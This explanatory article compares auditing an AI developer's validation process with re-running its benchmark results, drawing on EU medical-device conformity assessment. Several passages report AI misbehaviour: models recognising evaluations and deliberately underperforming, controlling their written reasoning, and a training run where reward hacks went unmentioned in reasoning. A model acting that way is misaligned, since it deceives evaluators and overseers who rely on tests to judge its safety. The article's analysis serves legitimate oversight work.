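# Auditing an AI developer's validation process rather than its test results

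## What is the difference between auditing a validation process and checking test results?

AI developers test their models before release and publish some of the results, often in a document called a system card. Customers, regulators and insurers use these results to judge whether a model is safe enough to rely on, but few can see how the developer arrived at them. An independent auditor acting on their behalf can check the results or inspect the validation process, which is everything the developer does to establish that a system is fit for release: choosing the tests, running them, recording and judging the outcomes, and acting on them.

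European regulators have inspected processes for decades, especially in medical devices, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. The difference is easier to see in a small example.

### One claim, three checks

Suppose a developer announces that its new model failed none of 1,000 safety test prompts. Each prompt asks for something the model should refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and the model fails if it helps.

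The easiest check is to read the reported result, meaning the score as the developer published or submitted it. For example, a model might get through 1,000 test prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p passes about 0.3%. The result is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is under 0.3%. A model that receives 100,000 such requests a day could still fail up to 300 times daily. But the calculation only works if the prompts resemble the requests that real users will send, and if the developer ran the test once and counted everything, both of which the reader has to take on trust.

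An auditor who trusts the developer less can use re-performance, which means repeating a test or check that the developer says it carried out. The auditor obtains the prompts, the model and the rule for grading answers, runs all 1,000 prompts again and counts the failures. This would probably expose an invented score or a grading error, and it could also reveal that the developer tested one version of the model and sold another. If the auditor also finds zero failures, the developer's claim is confirmed but may still be weak evidence about the model. The developer may have written 3,000 prompts and kept only the 1,000 that the model handled well, in which case repeating the test will give a reassuring score every time. The auditor could write new prompts instead, but that would be a fresh test of the model and would reveal little about how the developer tests.

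A process audit examines how people organise, do and record their work, rather than testing the product. The auditor might never prompt the model. Instead, the auditor questions staff and reads files to find out who chose the prompts, whether that person had already seen the model's answers, and how many runs the developer dropped. The auditor also asks who had the power to stop the release and whether anyone has ever used that power.

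A developer can change its published result by leaving out some test runs. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompts can produce a different number of failures each time. If a model fails one time in 1,000 on average, a single run of a 1,000-prompt test has about a 37% chance of showing no failures. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best run, that chance rises to about 90%, and the announcement looks the same in both cases. An auditor who repeats the test once has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, but the developer can attribute it to bad luck. A complete log of runs would show whether the developer had left any out.

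A process audit depends on records and interviews that the developer supplies, and the records must be complete for it to work. Even when the records are honest, a company can follow sensible procedures fully and still release a dangerous model.

An auditor can read the developer's test scores, repeat the tests, or audit the validation process, and can combine these approaches. Reading a score requires trusting the developer, repeating a test requires access to the model, and auditing the process requires access to the company's staff and files. People often discuss this as a choice between process and results, which groups the first two approaches together despite their different requirements.

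Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a slightly different distinction in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models. They define verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing a model or the organisation behind it. Re-performance is verification in this sense. A process audit involves both, because statements about the process, such as "we ran the test once", are also claims to verify. They also point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

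### "Audit" and "assurance"

The word "audit" can refer to both activities. Mökander's review of the field, *Auditing of AI* (2023), separates technology-oriented audits, which examine what an AI system does, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its provider governs and manages its work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adopts the same division.

Mökander's history of auditing partly explains why the word "audit" covers both examining a process and testing its results. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. Safety auditors later inspected workplaces to check whether businesses followed their own policies and the law. Meanwhile, social scientists used "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In a well-known one from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that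 were similar except for the names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. They found this without seeing any employer's hiring procedures. Researchers who test AI systems for discrimination work in much the same way, while a safety auditor would start with the procedures.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on business accounting to distinguish audit from assurance. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance covers both the outcomes and the process that led to them, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to help the developer improve. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both.

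For Brundage and colleagues, an audit examines an organisation's "activities, records, technologies, and claims", which includes its validation process. When a developer announces that its model passed an independent audit, it could therefore mean that the auditor checked the model's test answers or spent weeks going through the developer's records, so it helps to ask what the auditor examined.

### The New Approach

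The European system grew out of a trade problem. Under what officials now call the Old Approach, national authorities wrote detailed technical rules for products, and in some sectors they issued the certificates themselves. The European Commission's manual on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), attributes the detail mostly to a lack of confidence in manufacturers' rigour. Common European rules of this type were slow to arrive because they needed unanimous agreement until 1986. Meanwhile, in a 1979 case about the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon, the European Court of Justice ruled that member states must in principle accept goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community, which meant that authorities had to let in products they could not vouch for.

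The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985) set out the New Approach. Lawmakers would set only essential requirements, mainly for safety, and standards organisations would write the technical specifications. Manufacturers could choose whether to follow these standards, but authorities had to presume that a product made to them met the law. A manufacturer who didn't follow them had to prove that the product met the law. For example, the law might require that an implant's materials not harm the patient, and the standard would describe which materials to test and how.

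A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request. The legal presumption begins once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standards are voluntary, but Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU’s New Approach* that most manufacturers follow them in practice.

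The weak point is speed. A European standard takes six years on average, according to a Commission estimate that EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that it expects to cut this to four years, which is still a very long time in AI. The proposal includes "common specifications" as a fallback. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the regulation.

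Negotiators soon found that requirements and standards did not create enough trust between member states, so someone also had to check that products complied. This check, called conformity assessment, establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) defines it broadly, covering requirements for "a product, process, service, system, person or body". Lawmakers choose the procedure for each sector from a set of options. These range from manufacturers checking their own production of simple products to an outside body examining the design and the manufacturer's entire quality management system for risky or complex ones.

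A quality management system, or quality system for short, is a company's documented procedures, responsibilities and records for making a product that meets its requirements. In a factory, it might include procedures for checking incoming materials and handling complaints. For the developer with the 1,000 prompts, it would include a written rule for choosing prompts, a log of every run and the name of the person who approves a release.

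The European Commission gives a practical reason to inspect a production system and not only its goods, which is that certifying every item is not necessarily effective in mass production. An auditor who finds that a factory works reliably can have some confidence in items that nobody tested. This applies only partly to AI. A developer can copy a finished model exactly, so the copies do not vary. However, users send varied requests, far too many to test, and the model itself changes as the developer updates it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes of this kind can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

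When the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the product. Legally, this marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the applicable requirements, not an official seal of approval. The manufacturer takes full responsibility for it, even if an outside body was involved.

That outside body is called a notified body. It is an organisation, usually a private company, that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The name comes from the member state's duty to notify the Commission of the designation. A notifying authority in each country designates and supervises these bodies, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The EU's AI Act uses the same arrangement, requiring a notified body to assess some high-risk AI systems and leaving developers to assess others themselves.

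### Who pays whom

The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. It may choose any body with the right designation, including one in another country. The European Commission's page on notified bodies describes conformity assessment as "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest". Patients and other users are not parties to the contract.

The law tries to deal with the conflict of interest by forbidding its effects. The European Parliament and Council require notified bodies to be free from "all pressures and inducements, particularly financial" that might influence their judgement. They also bar notifying authorities from selling assessments or consultancy. But a notified body's income still comes from the companies it judges, and a client that dislikes one body can approach another. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen recount that the French manufacturer PIP, a client of the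 German certification company TÜV Rheinland, kept its approval for years while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone.

AI developers have a similar relationship with their auditors, but fewer laws govern it. Developers that let outsiders see non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely learns the terms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

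### The main positions

Some argue that process audits find problems that test scores don't show. Brundage and colleagues hold that testing a model, however rigorously, is not enough, because risk also comes from how a company secures its systems and makes its decisions. They use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has revealed everything relevant, such as all its training runs, and rerunning a published test does not solve it.

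Sceptics reply that process audits certify paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Mökander, who discusses the book, is more charitable and thinks regular, open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. But he also reports a finding from safety auditing that box-ticking can make accidents more likely by creating a false sense of security. Brundage and colleagues, who support AI audits, list the "checkbox exercise" among the risks of their own proposal.

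Mökander concludes that auditors need to examine both the technology and the process, and complains that researchers who study one rarely talk to those who study the other. Kim and colleagues agree, because they think each gives useful but incomplete signals about a system's quality. They treat the claim that a better process leads to a better system as a widely accepted premise, not as something they have shown, and say that a proper test would require long-term studies across several fields.

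## What can a reported benchmark result hide?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare models. An accurate benchmark score can still mislead. Some of the reasons are statistical, and others lie in the software around the model, the model's training, or its ability to detect a test. An auditor can solve only some of these problems by repeating the test.

### Too few trials

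The 0.3% limit for the developer with 1,000 clean prompts follows from a general rule that, at 95% confidence, n clean trials limit the failure rate to about 3/n. The limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in a million requests.

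The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but test writers can easily produce a large set of prompts by rewording a smaller one. If the 1,000 prompts are 50 ideas in 20 wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of an idea alike, the developer has in effect run 50 trials. The limit is then about 6%, even though the published count of 1,000 is correct. Real users also don't choose their requests at random. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the model's refusals can reuse and share it.

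Drug makers faced the sampling problem long before AI developers did. A sterility test uses up the bottle it examines, so a factory can only test a sample. If 1% of the bottles in a batch are contaminated, a random sample of 20 will contain no contaminated bottles about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and the batch will pass. In 1972 several patients died at a hospital in Devonport, England, after receiving contaminated infusion fluid from a batch that had passed its sterility test. Air trapped in the steriliser had kept some of the bottles from getting hot enough.

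Failures like this led drug regulators towards "process validation", which means showing with documented evidence that a production process reliably makes a good product. To validate a steriliser, the manufacturer places temperature sensors throughout a full load and checks that even the coldest spot stays hot enough for long enough, which gives some assurance about the bottles that nobody opens for testing.

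A temperature record can partly replace opening bottles to test them because microbiologists understand well how heat kills bacteria. AI developers have no equivalent measurement, since nobody knows of a property of the training process that guarantees safe behaviour. Inspecting a developer's process can therefore show whether its evidence is honest and complete, but it can't yet replace testing in the same way.

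### The best of many runs

A developer that runs a test many times and publishes only the best run will overstate its model's score by a predictable amount. Suppose the scores from separate runs are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.7 points, higher than 80%, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 83.7%.

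Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

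To measure how much luck could help, researchers entered the same model twice without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052. Four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them, so whether the model beat those four depended on which copy the researchers published. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 20 identical copies would score about 19 points above the model's true score on average.

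A company would normally enter versions that differ. Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and picking the better version is sensible if the company then releases it. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but reported it as roughly 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. The evidence from the experiments that an advantage exists is stronger than the evidence from the simulation about its size.

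Private testing also gave companies more of Arena users' questions to train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. An outsider who reran ArenaHard would also get the higher score, and would need to know about the training data to see how narrow the improvement was.

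Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once. They disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The Arena's organisers disputed the analysis and argued that it makes little sense to show the public scores for unreleased models it can't try. But the public may not have been able to try some of the listed models either, because the Arena did not guarantee that a listed version matched the one on sale. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged the results.

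### The software around the model

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The same model scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, runs models in two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. TNW points out that the model still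 scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's general results page, Fable 5.2 scores 97.72% and GPT-6.2 scores 100%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the earlier version, reported a score of 99.9%. Journalists, including those at TNW, mistakenly compared this with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored on the standard harness. TNW later corrected its coverage. The fair comparison is 7.8% against 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

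OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the higher figures. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so it considers the higher score closer to what customers get. ARC Prize replied, The Decoder reported, that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize's figure is more useful to researchers comparing models, though a customer choosing a product would get more use from OpenAI's.

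In safety testing, by contrast, a developer can benefit from a low score. A harness with a poor memory helps a developer that wants to show that its model can't carry out a cyberattack. If someone tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in a harness that held it back as much as the standard one did on the puzzle games, the model would look much safer than it is. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and readers need to know how hard the developer tried to do this before they can interpret a low score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

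Published figures can also change without explanation. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. The reported hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the test harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI defended late changes as normal, because developers are still adjusting versions and grading in the last hours before a launch. But he wants companies to state what they changed. A dated internal record would show whether OpenAI was correcting errors or looking for better numbers.

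### Best case and worst case

A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get it right at least once in three independent tries 99.9% of the time, but on all three tries only 73% of the time. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's score. Someone looking for a mathematical proof needs only one try to succeed, while a hospital that uses a model to read prescriptions needs every answer to be right.

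A score that gives credit for any success in several tries measures a model's ceiling and hides its floor.

Even with generous scoring, models can do badly on tasks that people manage. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about images, all of which people can solve. The best of eight models scored 65.6% under pass@3, which usually means that a model gets credit for a question if any of three tries succeeds. A stricter rule would have produced the same score or a lower one.

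Safety claims usually depend on the worst case. A developer could truthfully report that its model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. If the model's answers vary independently from one attempt to the next, a person who asks 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. An inspector who repeated the laboratory test would have got the same clean result every time. Researchers at West Virginia University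 found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test prompts often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Those models are now several generations old, and the experiment didn't measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

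Developers now treat the possibility that a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms as a safety issue. In its Gemini 4 report, Google gives "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" its own section under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One way to detect this is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs that it suspects a test. This is less reliable if the model can control what it writes there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be very good at such control. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

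### A training mistake behind a better score

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which one measure of a model's honesty would have been badly misleading. Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task, such as writing code that only works on the grader's examples. In this run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

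According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's report, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a good guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

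If a developer had published only how often its model mentioned taking shortcuts, the figure would have shown a drop of more than half, and an auditor who repeated the count would have confirmed it. Examining the training records could have shown the auditor that the penalty had affected the model's reasoning, and that the improvement therefore shouldn't be trusted.

This was a single small run that did not feed into any production model, so it is weak evidence about how often such mistakes happen. Looking at the solutions would also have revealed a problem, since hacking became more common in them. Google found the mistake itself, and it is unknown whether an outside auditor would have found it from the records.

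### The case for results

Defenders of testing can point out that outsiders caught Volkswagen with a product test, by measuring exhaust gas, and needed no access to the company's offices or files. A test result is also direct evidence of behaviour. If a model gives instructions for a nerve agent during a test, the answer is just as dangerous when the developer has kept good records of its procedures.

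Results are also easier to compare than release procedures, which have no common scale. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a difference far too large to be luck. Repeating a test can also be cheap. The most expensive of ARC Prize's GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $48,000, and a foundation could pay for such a run without needing access to OpenAI's records.

Better reporting would fix many of the problems above. Developers could publish every run, name the harness, and give worst-case as well as average scores. ARC Prize already publishes results from both harnesses. Published results should include more of this information, but someone still has to check that no runs were left out. A public leaderboard can do that for the tests it carries out itself. For tests inside a company, the evidence is in the company's own records.

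### What repeating the test can settle

Re-performance works well against some of these problems and barely touches others.

| Problem | What repeating the test reveals | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented score or grading error | Usually exposes it | The original answers and grading rule |
| Too few trials | Little, if the prompts stay the same | New, independent prompts |
| Best of many runs | A truer score, but not the missing runs | A complete log of runs |
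| Favourable harness | Nothing, if the auditor copies the harness | The settings that customers or attackers would use |
| Best-case scoring | The gap, if the auditor runs each question several times | The developer's scoring rule |
| Recognition of the test | The same misleading score | Tests that look like ordinary use |
| Penalty on written reasoning | The same misleading score | Training records and checks of the finished work |

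The developer published 83.7%, the best of 20 runs. An auditor who repeats the test ten times will probably get an average within about a point of 80%. That average is enough for a customer who only wants to know how good the model is.

The auditor still can't tell whether the developer hid 19 runs or had one lucky run and reported it honestly. A single honest run would score 83.7% or higher about 3% of the time, and a developer that publishes dozens of scores will get some that are this lucky. The difference hardly matters to a customer interested in that one score. A regulator who must rely on hundreds of the developer's other results, most of which nobody will repeat, has much more reason to ask for the log.

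## How does a notified body audit a quality system?

Notified bodies can ask medical device manufacturers for internal records that outsiders rarely get from AI developers. Their powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known in the industry as the Medical Device Regulation. Annex VII covers how notified bodies must organise their work, and Annex IX covers how they assess a manufacturer's quality system and its technical documentation, which describes a product's design, tests and risks.

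Suppose a company with 120 employees wants to sell a new artificial hip. The company cuts the socket's plastic liner from polyethylene bars that it buys from a supplier. EU law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and artificial hips are in class III, the highest. The company already sells an older model with the same type of liner, so its factory is running when the auditors arrive.

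### Choosing a notified body

The company can choose among the notified bodies whose designation covers artificial hips. In February 2026 there were 52 notified bodies for medical devices of all kinds, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys them for the European Commission. The institute counted 13,619 clients of these bodies in December 2025, about 90% of them small or medium-sized firms. All but four of the bodies were taking new clients.

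Before quoting a price, a notified body must check that the product counts as a medical device and that its risk class is right. The European Union also forbids notified bodies from suggesting in their advertising that they are quicker, easier or less strict than their competitors.

From 25 February 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) will require notified bodies to give more detailed quotations. A notified body must first ask the manufacturer how many people work at each site, in how many shifts, and which suppliers do relevant work, so that it can estimate how long the auditors will need. It must then estimate the total cost, including typical costs for later audits, and warn the manufacturer before exceeding that estimate by more than 10%. Fees are hard to compare at present, but from 2028 each body must publish the median total cost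 of its assessments every year.

The company then submits a formal application, which includes documents describing its quality system, a draft of its legal declaration that the hip complies, and its plans for collecting clinical evidence and following up patients. It must also declare that no other notified body has an application for the same quality system, or give details of any earlier one. Notified bodies must report refused and withdrawn applications to an electronic system that other bodies can read, so a company can't easily hide a refusal from the next body.

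By the end of February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 of the 31,902 applications that manufacturers had lodged under the regulation, or about 3%. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey found that the reasons were mostly administrative: 30% were that the device fell outside the body's designation, and 25% that the application was incomplete. A few bodies mentioned unresolved nonconformities, which are findings that a manufacturer does not meet a requirement. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how strict the audits are, especially since a company with a bad audit can correct the problems or withdraw its application. The survey gives no figure for certificates that notified bodies later suspended or withdrew.

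### Reading the documents

The auditors start with the quality manual, the written procedures and the records. The European Union requires these to cover who is responsible for what, how the company controls its design and its suppliers, and what happens to products that fail inspection. The company must also describe which tests it runs, how often, and with what equipment, and be able to trace that equipment's calibration.

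The notified body uses these documents to draw up an audit programme that covers the whole quality system. It also identifies the important suppliers and considers whether to visit them. At this stage the auditors have not yet checked that the factory works as the documents describe.

Many submissions are incomplete. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of their submissions arrived with all the necessary documents.

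### What ISO 13485 changes

ISO 13485 is the international standard for quality systems in the medical device industry. It requires procedures for activities such as designing products, choosing suppliers, checking purchased materials, handling complaints and correcting mistakes. It does not set limits for particular products, such as how fast a hip liner may wear. The European Commission (2026) also lists standards for particular products, such as one on testing medical gloves for holes.

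The Commission has cited the European edition of ISO 13485 in the Official Journal. If a company follows that edition, EU law therefore requires the notified body to presume that the company's quality system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless the body can justify a different conclusion. The body still has to check that the company follows the standard.

For example, the hip company's procedure for approving new suppliers meets ISO 13485. An auditor may think a better procedure exists, but she can't refuse a certificate for that reason alone. She would need to show why following the standard falls short of the law in this case. The presumption makes audits more consistent and protects companies from an auditor's personal preferences. It also gives the people who write the standard a lot of influence, because thousands of audits can miss a problem that the standard doesn't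 cover.

The presumption doesn't cover legal requirements that the standard leaves out, such as the regulation's detailed rules on clinical evidence. The auditors must check the company against those requirements directly. A company can buy a separate ISO 13485 certificate, but it still needs the EU one.

### At the factory

At least one member of the audit team must have experience assessing the technology, in this case orthopaedic implants. The European Union requires the team to examine design, production, purchasing, corrective action and patient follow-up after sale. The team must also audit a supplier on site if the supplier's work significantly affects the finished product, particularly when the manufacturer can't show that it has the supplier under control.

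Suppose two auditors spend five days at the hip factory. They ask an engineer why the new liner is thinner than the old one and where she recorded the decision. They ask a machine operator what he does with a liner that is too large, and compare his answer with the written procedure. They also pick up a measuring gauge, note its serial number and ask for its calibration record. Most of their physical checks are like this, and they watch the staff measure liners rather than measuring any themselves.

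Auditors can only look at a sample of the records. If the company received 200 deliveries of polyethylene last year and failed to test 10 of them, an auditor who picks 12 deliveries at random has about a 53% chance of picking none of the untested ones. A process audit therefore has a sampling problem, much like the one that affects safety prompts. An experienced auditor can improve the odds by choosing deliveries from weeks when something was likely to go wrong, such as during holidays or a change of staff.

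### One missing supplier check

In the storeroom, one of the auditors picks up a finished liner and notes its batch number. Production records link the batch to one delivery of polyethylene bars. The company's purchasing procedure requires a technician to test a sample from every delivery before anyone uses the plastic. The auditor asks for the test record for this delivery, and nobody can find one. The company has only a supplier's certificate stating that the plastic met its specification.

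The auditor checks 11 more deliveries and finds test records for all of them. She then checks another 12 and finds two records missing. A storeroom worker explains that the technician was on holiday when all three deliveries came in, so his colleagues accepted the supplier's certificates instead. The auditor writes up a nonconformity that gives the requirement and the evidence: the procedure requires a test of every delivery, and the company has no test record for three of the 24 she examined.

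She then has to grade the finding. The European Union requires notified bodies to classify their findings consistently and refers them to standards and guidance for the details. Auditors commonly use two grades, minor and major. A nonconformity is major if it raises doubt about whether the quality system can do its job, and minor if it doesn't, as with one lost form. Here the same cause led to three missing tests, and the plastic may stay in a patient's body for decades, so the auditor grades the finding as major.

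The company has to deal with both the affected liners and the cause. It blocks the liners still in stock and tests plastic it kept from the three deliveries. All three samples pass. If one had failed, the company would have had to consider recalling hips it had already sold. It then finds that its stock software let anyone release a delivery without a test result. It changes the software and trains a second technician.

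The auditor reads the test reports and returns to the factory. There she tries to release an untested delivery in the software and cannot, which is a small case of re-performance. She also checks the 15 deliveries that have arrived since the change, finds a test record for each, and closes the nonconformity. The next annual audit will probably include a few more deliveries.

The auditor never tested the plastic. She relied on the company's test reports and on its word that the samples came from those three deliveries. The procedure works much better against carelessness than against fraud, because a dishonest company could have invented the missing records before she arrived, leaving her nothing to find.

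### The product file

For a class III device, the notified body must also review the product's technical documentation. Reviewers on its staff read the design, the risk analysis, the laboratory results and the clinical evidence. The hip company might argue that its new model is so similar to the old one that data from existing patients applies to both. The reviewers must decide whether that is reasonable, and the European Union requires them to record their conclusion.

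For lower-risk devices, meaning class IIa and most of class IIb, the notified body reviews the files for a representative sample and has to cover the whole range over the life of the certificate. Class IIb implants normally need a review for each device, but BSI (2026), a certification company, lists exceptions for well-established types such as sutures, dental fillings, screws and plates. The Commission extended the exceptions to more types in July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *New European Commission Delegated Regulations on Medical Devices* (2026).

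The notified body must carry out adequate physical or laboratory tests or ask the manufacturer to carry them out. If the hip company's file has a gap in its wear tests, the notified body can therefore ask the company to run the missing test in its own laboratory and send in the result.

EU law also offers type-examination, a route that depends more on testing. The notified body examines a specimen of the product and draws up its own test plan, and it may consider the manufacturer's test reports only if they come from a competent laboratory independent of the manufacturer. Manufacturers rarely use this route. Of the 18,010 certificates that the Austrian National Public Health Institute counted by February 2026, four came from type-examination and 14 from a procedure in which the notified body tests every product. Nearly all the others came from the audit of a quality system or the review of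 a product file.

For class III implants, the notified body also sends its report on the clinical evidence to the Commission, which passes it to an expert panel. The panel can give a scientific opinion within 60 days. It decides whether to give one based on how new the device is and whether similar devices have caused more harm than expected.

### The decision

The people who audited the factory and reviewed the file can only recommend whether to issue a certificate. EU rules require other staff at the notified body to do a final review and decide. These staff check that the reports are complete and that no open nonconformity prevents certification. They read what the auditors wrote and don't normally see the factory, so they can catch a weak argument more easily than something the auditors overlooked.

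If they approve, the hip company receives one certificate for its quality system and another for the product file. Just over half of the bodies that have issued both types of certificate told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that the process takes 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and another 31% said 19 to 24 months.

IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of a 2025 survey, reports that manufacturers account for 58% of the assessment time on average and notified bodies for 42%. If this still holds, the notified body's share of a 13-to-18-month assessment is about 5.5 to 7.6 months. From February 2027 the European Commission will allow 120 days for the audit, 90 days for the product file, and 20 days for the decision. The product file is reviewed in parallel with the audit, so the total is 140 days, or about 4.6 months,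 and many notified bodies will have to work faster. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions or corrects nonconformities, up to four times in the audit of a single site. A notified body can't refuse a certificate only because it ran out of time.

Certificates last up to five years. This may change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to abolish the fixed five-year cycle (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the reform in December 2026.

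### After the certificate

The notified body must return for a surveillance audit at least once every 12 months and make occasional unannounced visits. The auditors check that the company still follows the system they approved. They read complaints, quality control reports and staff training records, and can carry out or request tests if they doubt that the system works.

For class III devices, the European Union also requires tests of the parts or materials that are essential to the device and, where appropriate, a check that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished devices. Suppose one polyethylene bar is enough for 40 liners, and the hip company bought 250 bars in a year. If it had no plastic left over from the year before, it could have made at most 10,000 liners. If its sales records show 12,000, it must have got plastic from somewhere else. The auditor can discover this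 without testing any liners, as long as the purchase and sales figures are genuine.

Between visits, the notified body depends on the manufacturer to tell it about problems. Their contract requires the manufacturer to pass on its reports of serious incidents. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group wants notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, which would give them a source of information other than their clients.

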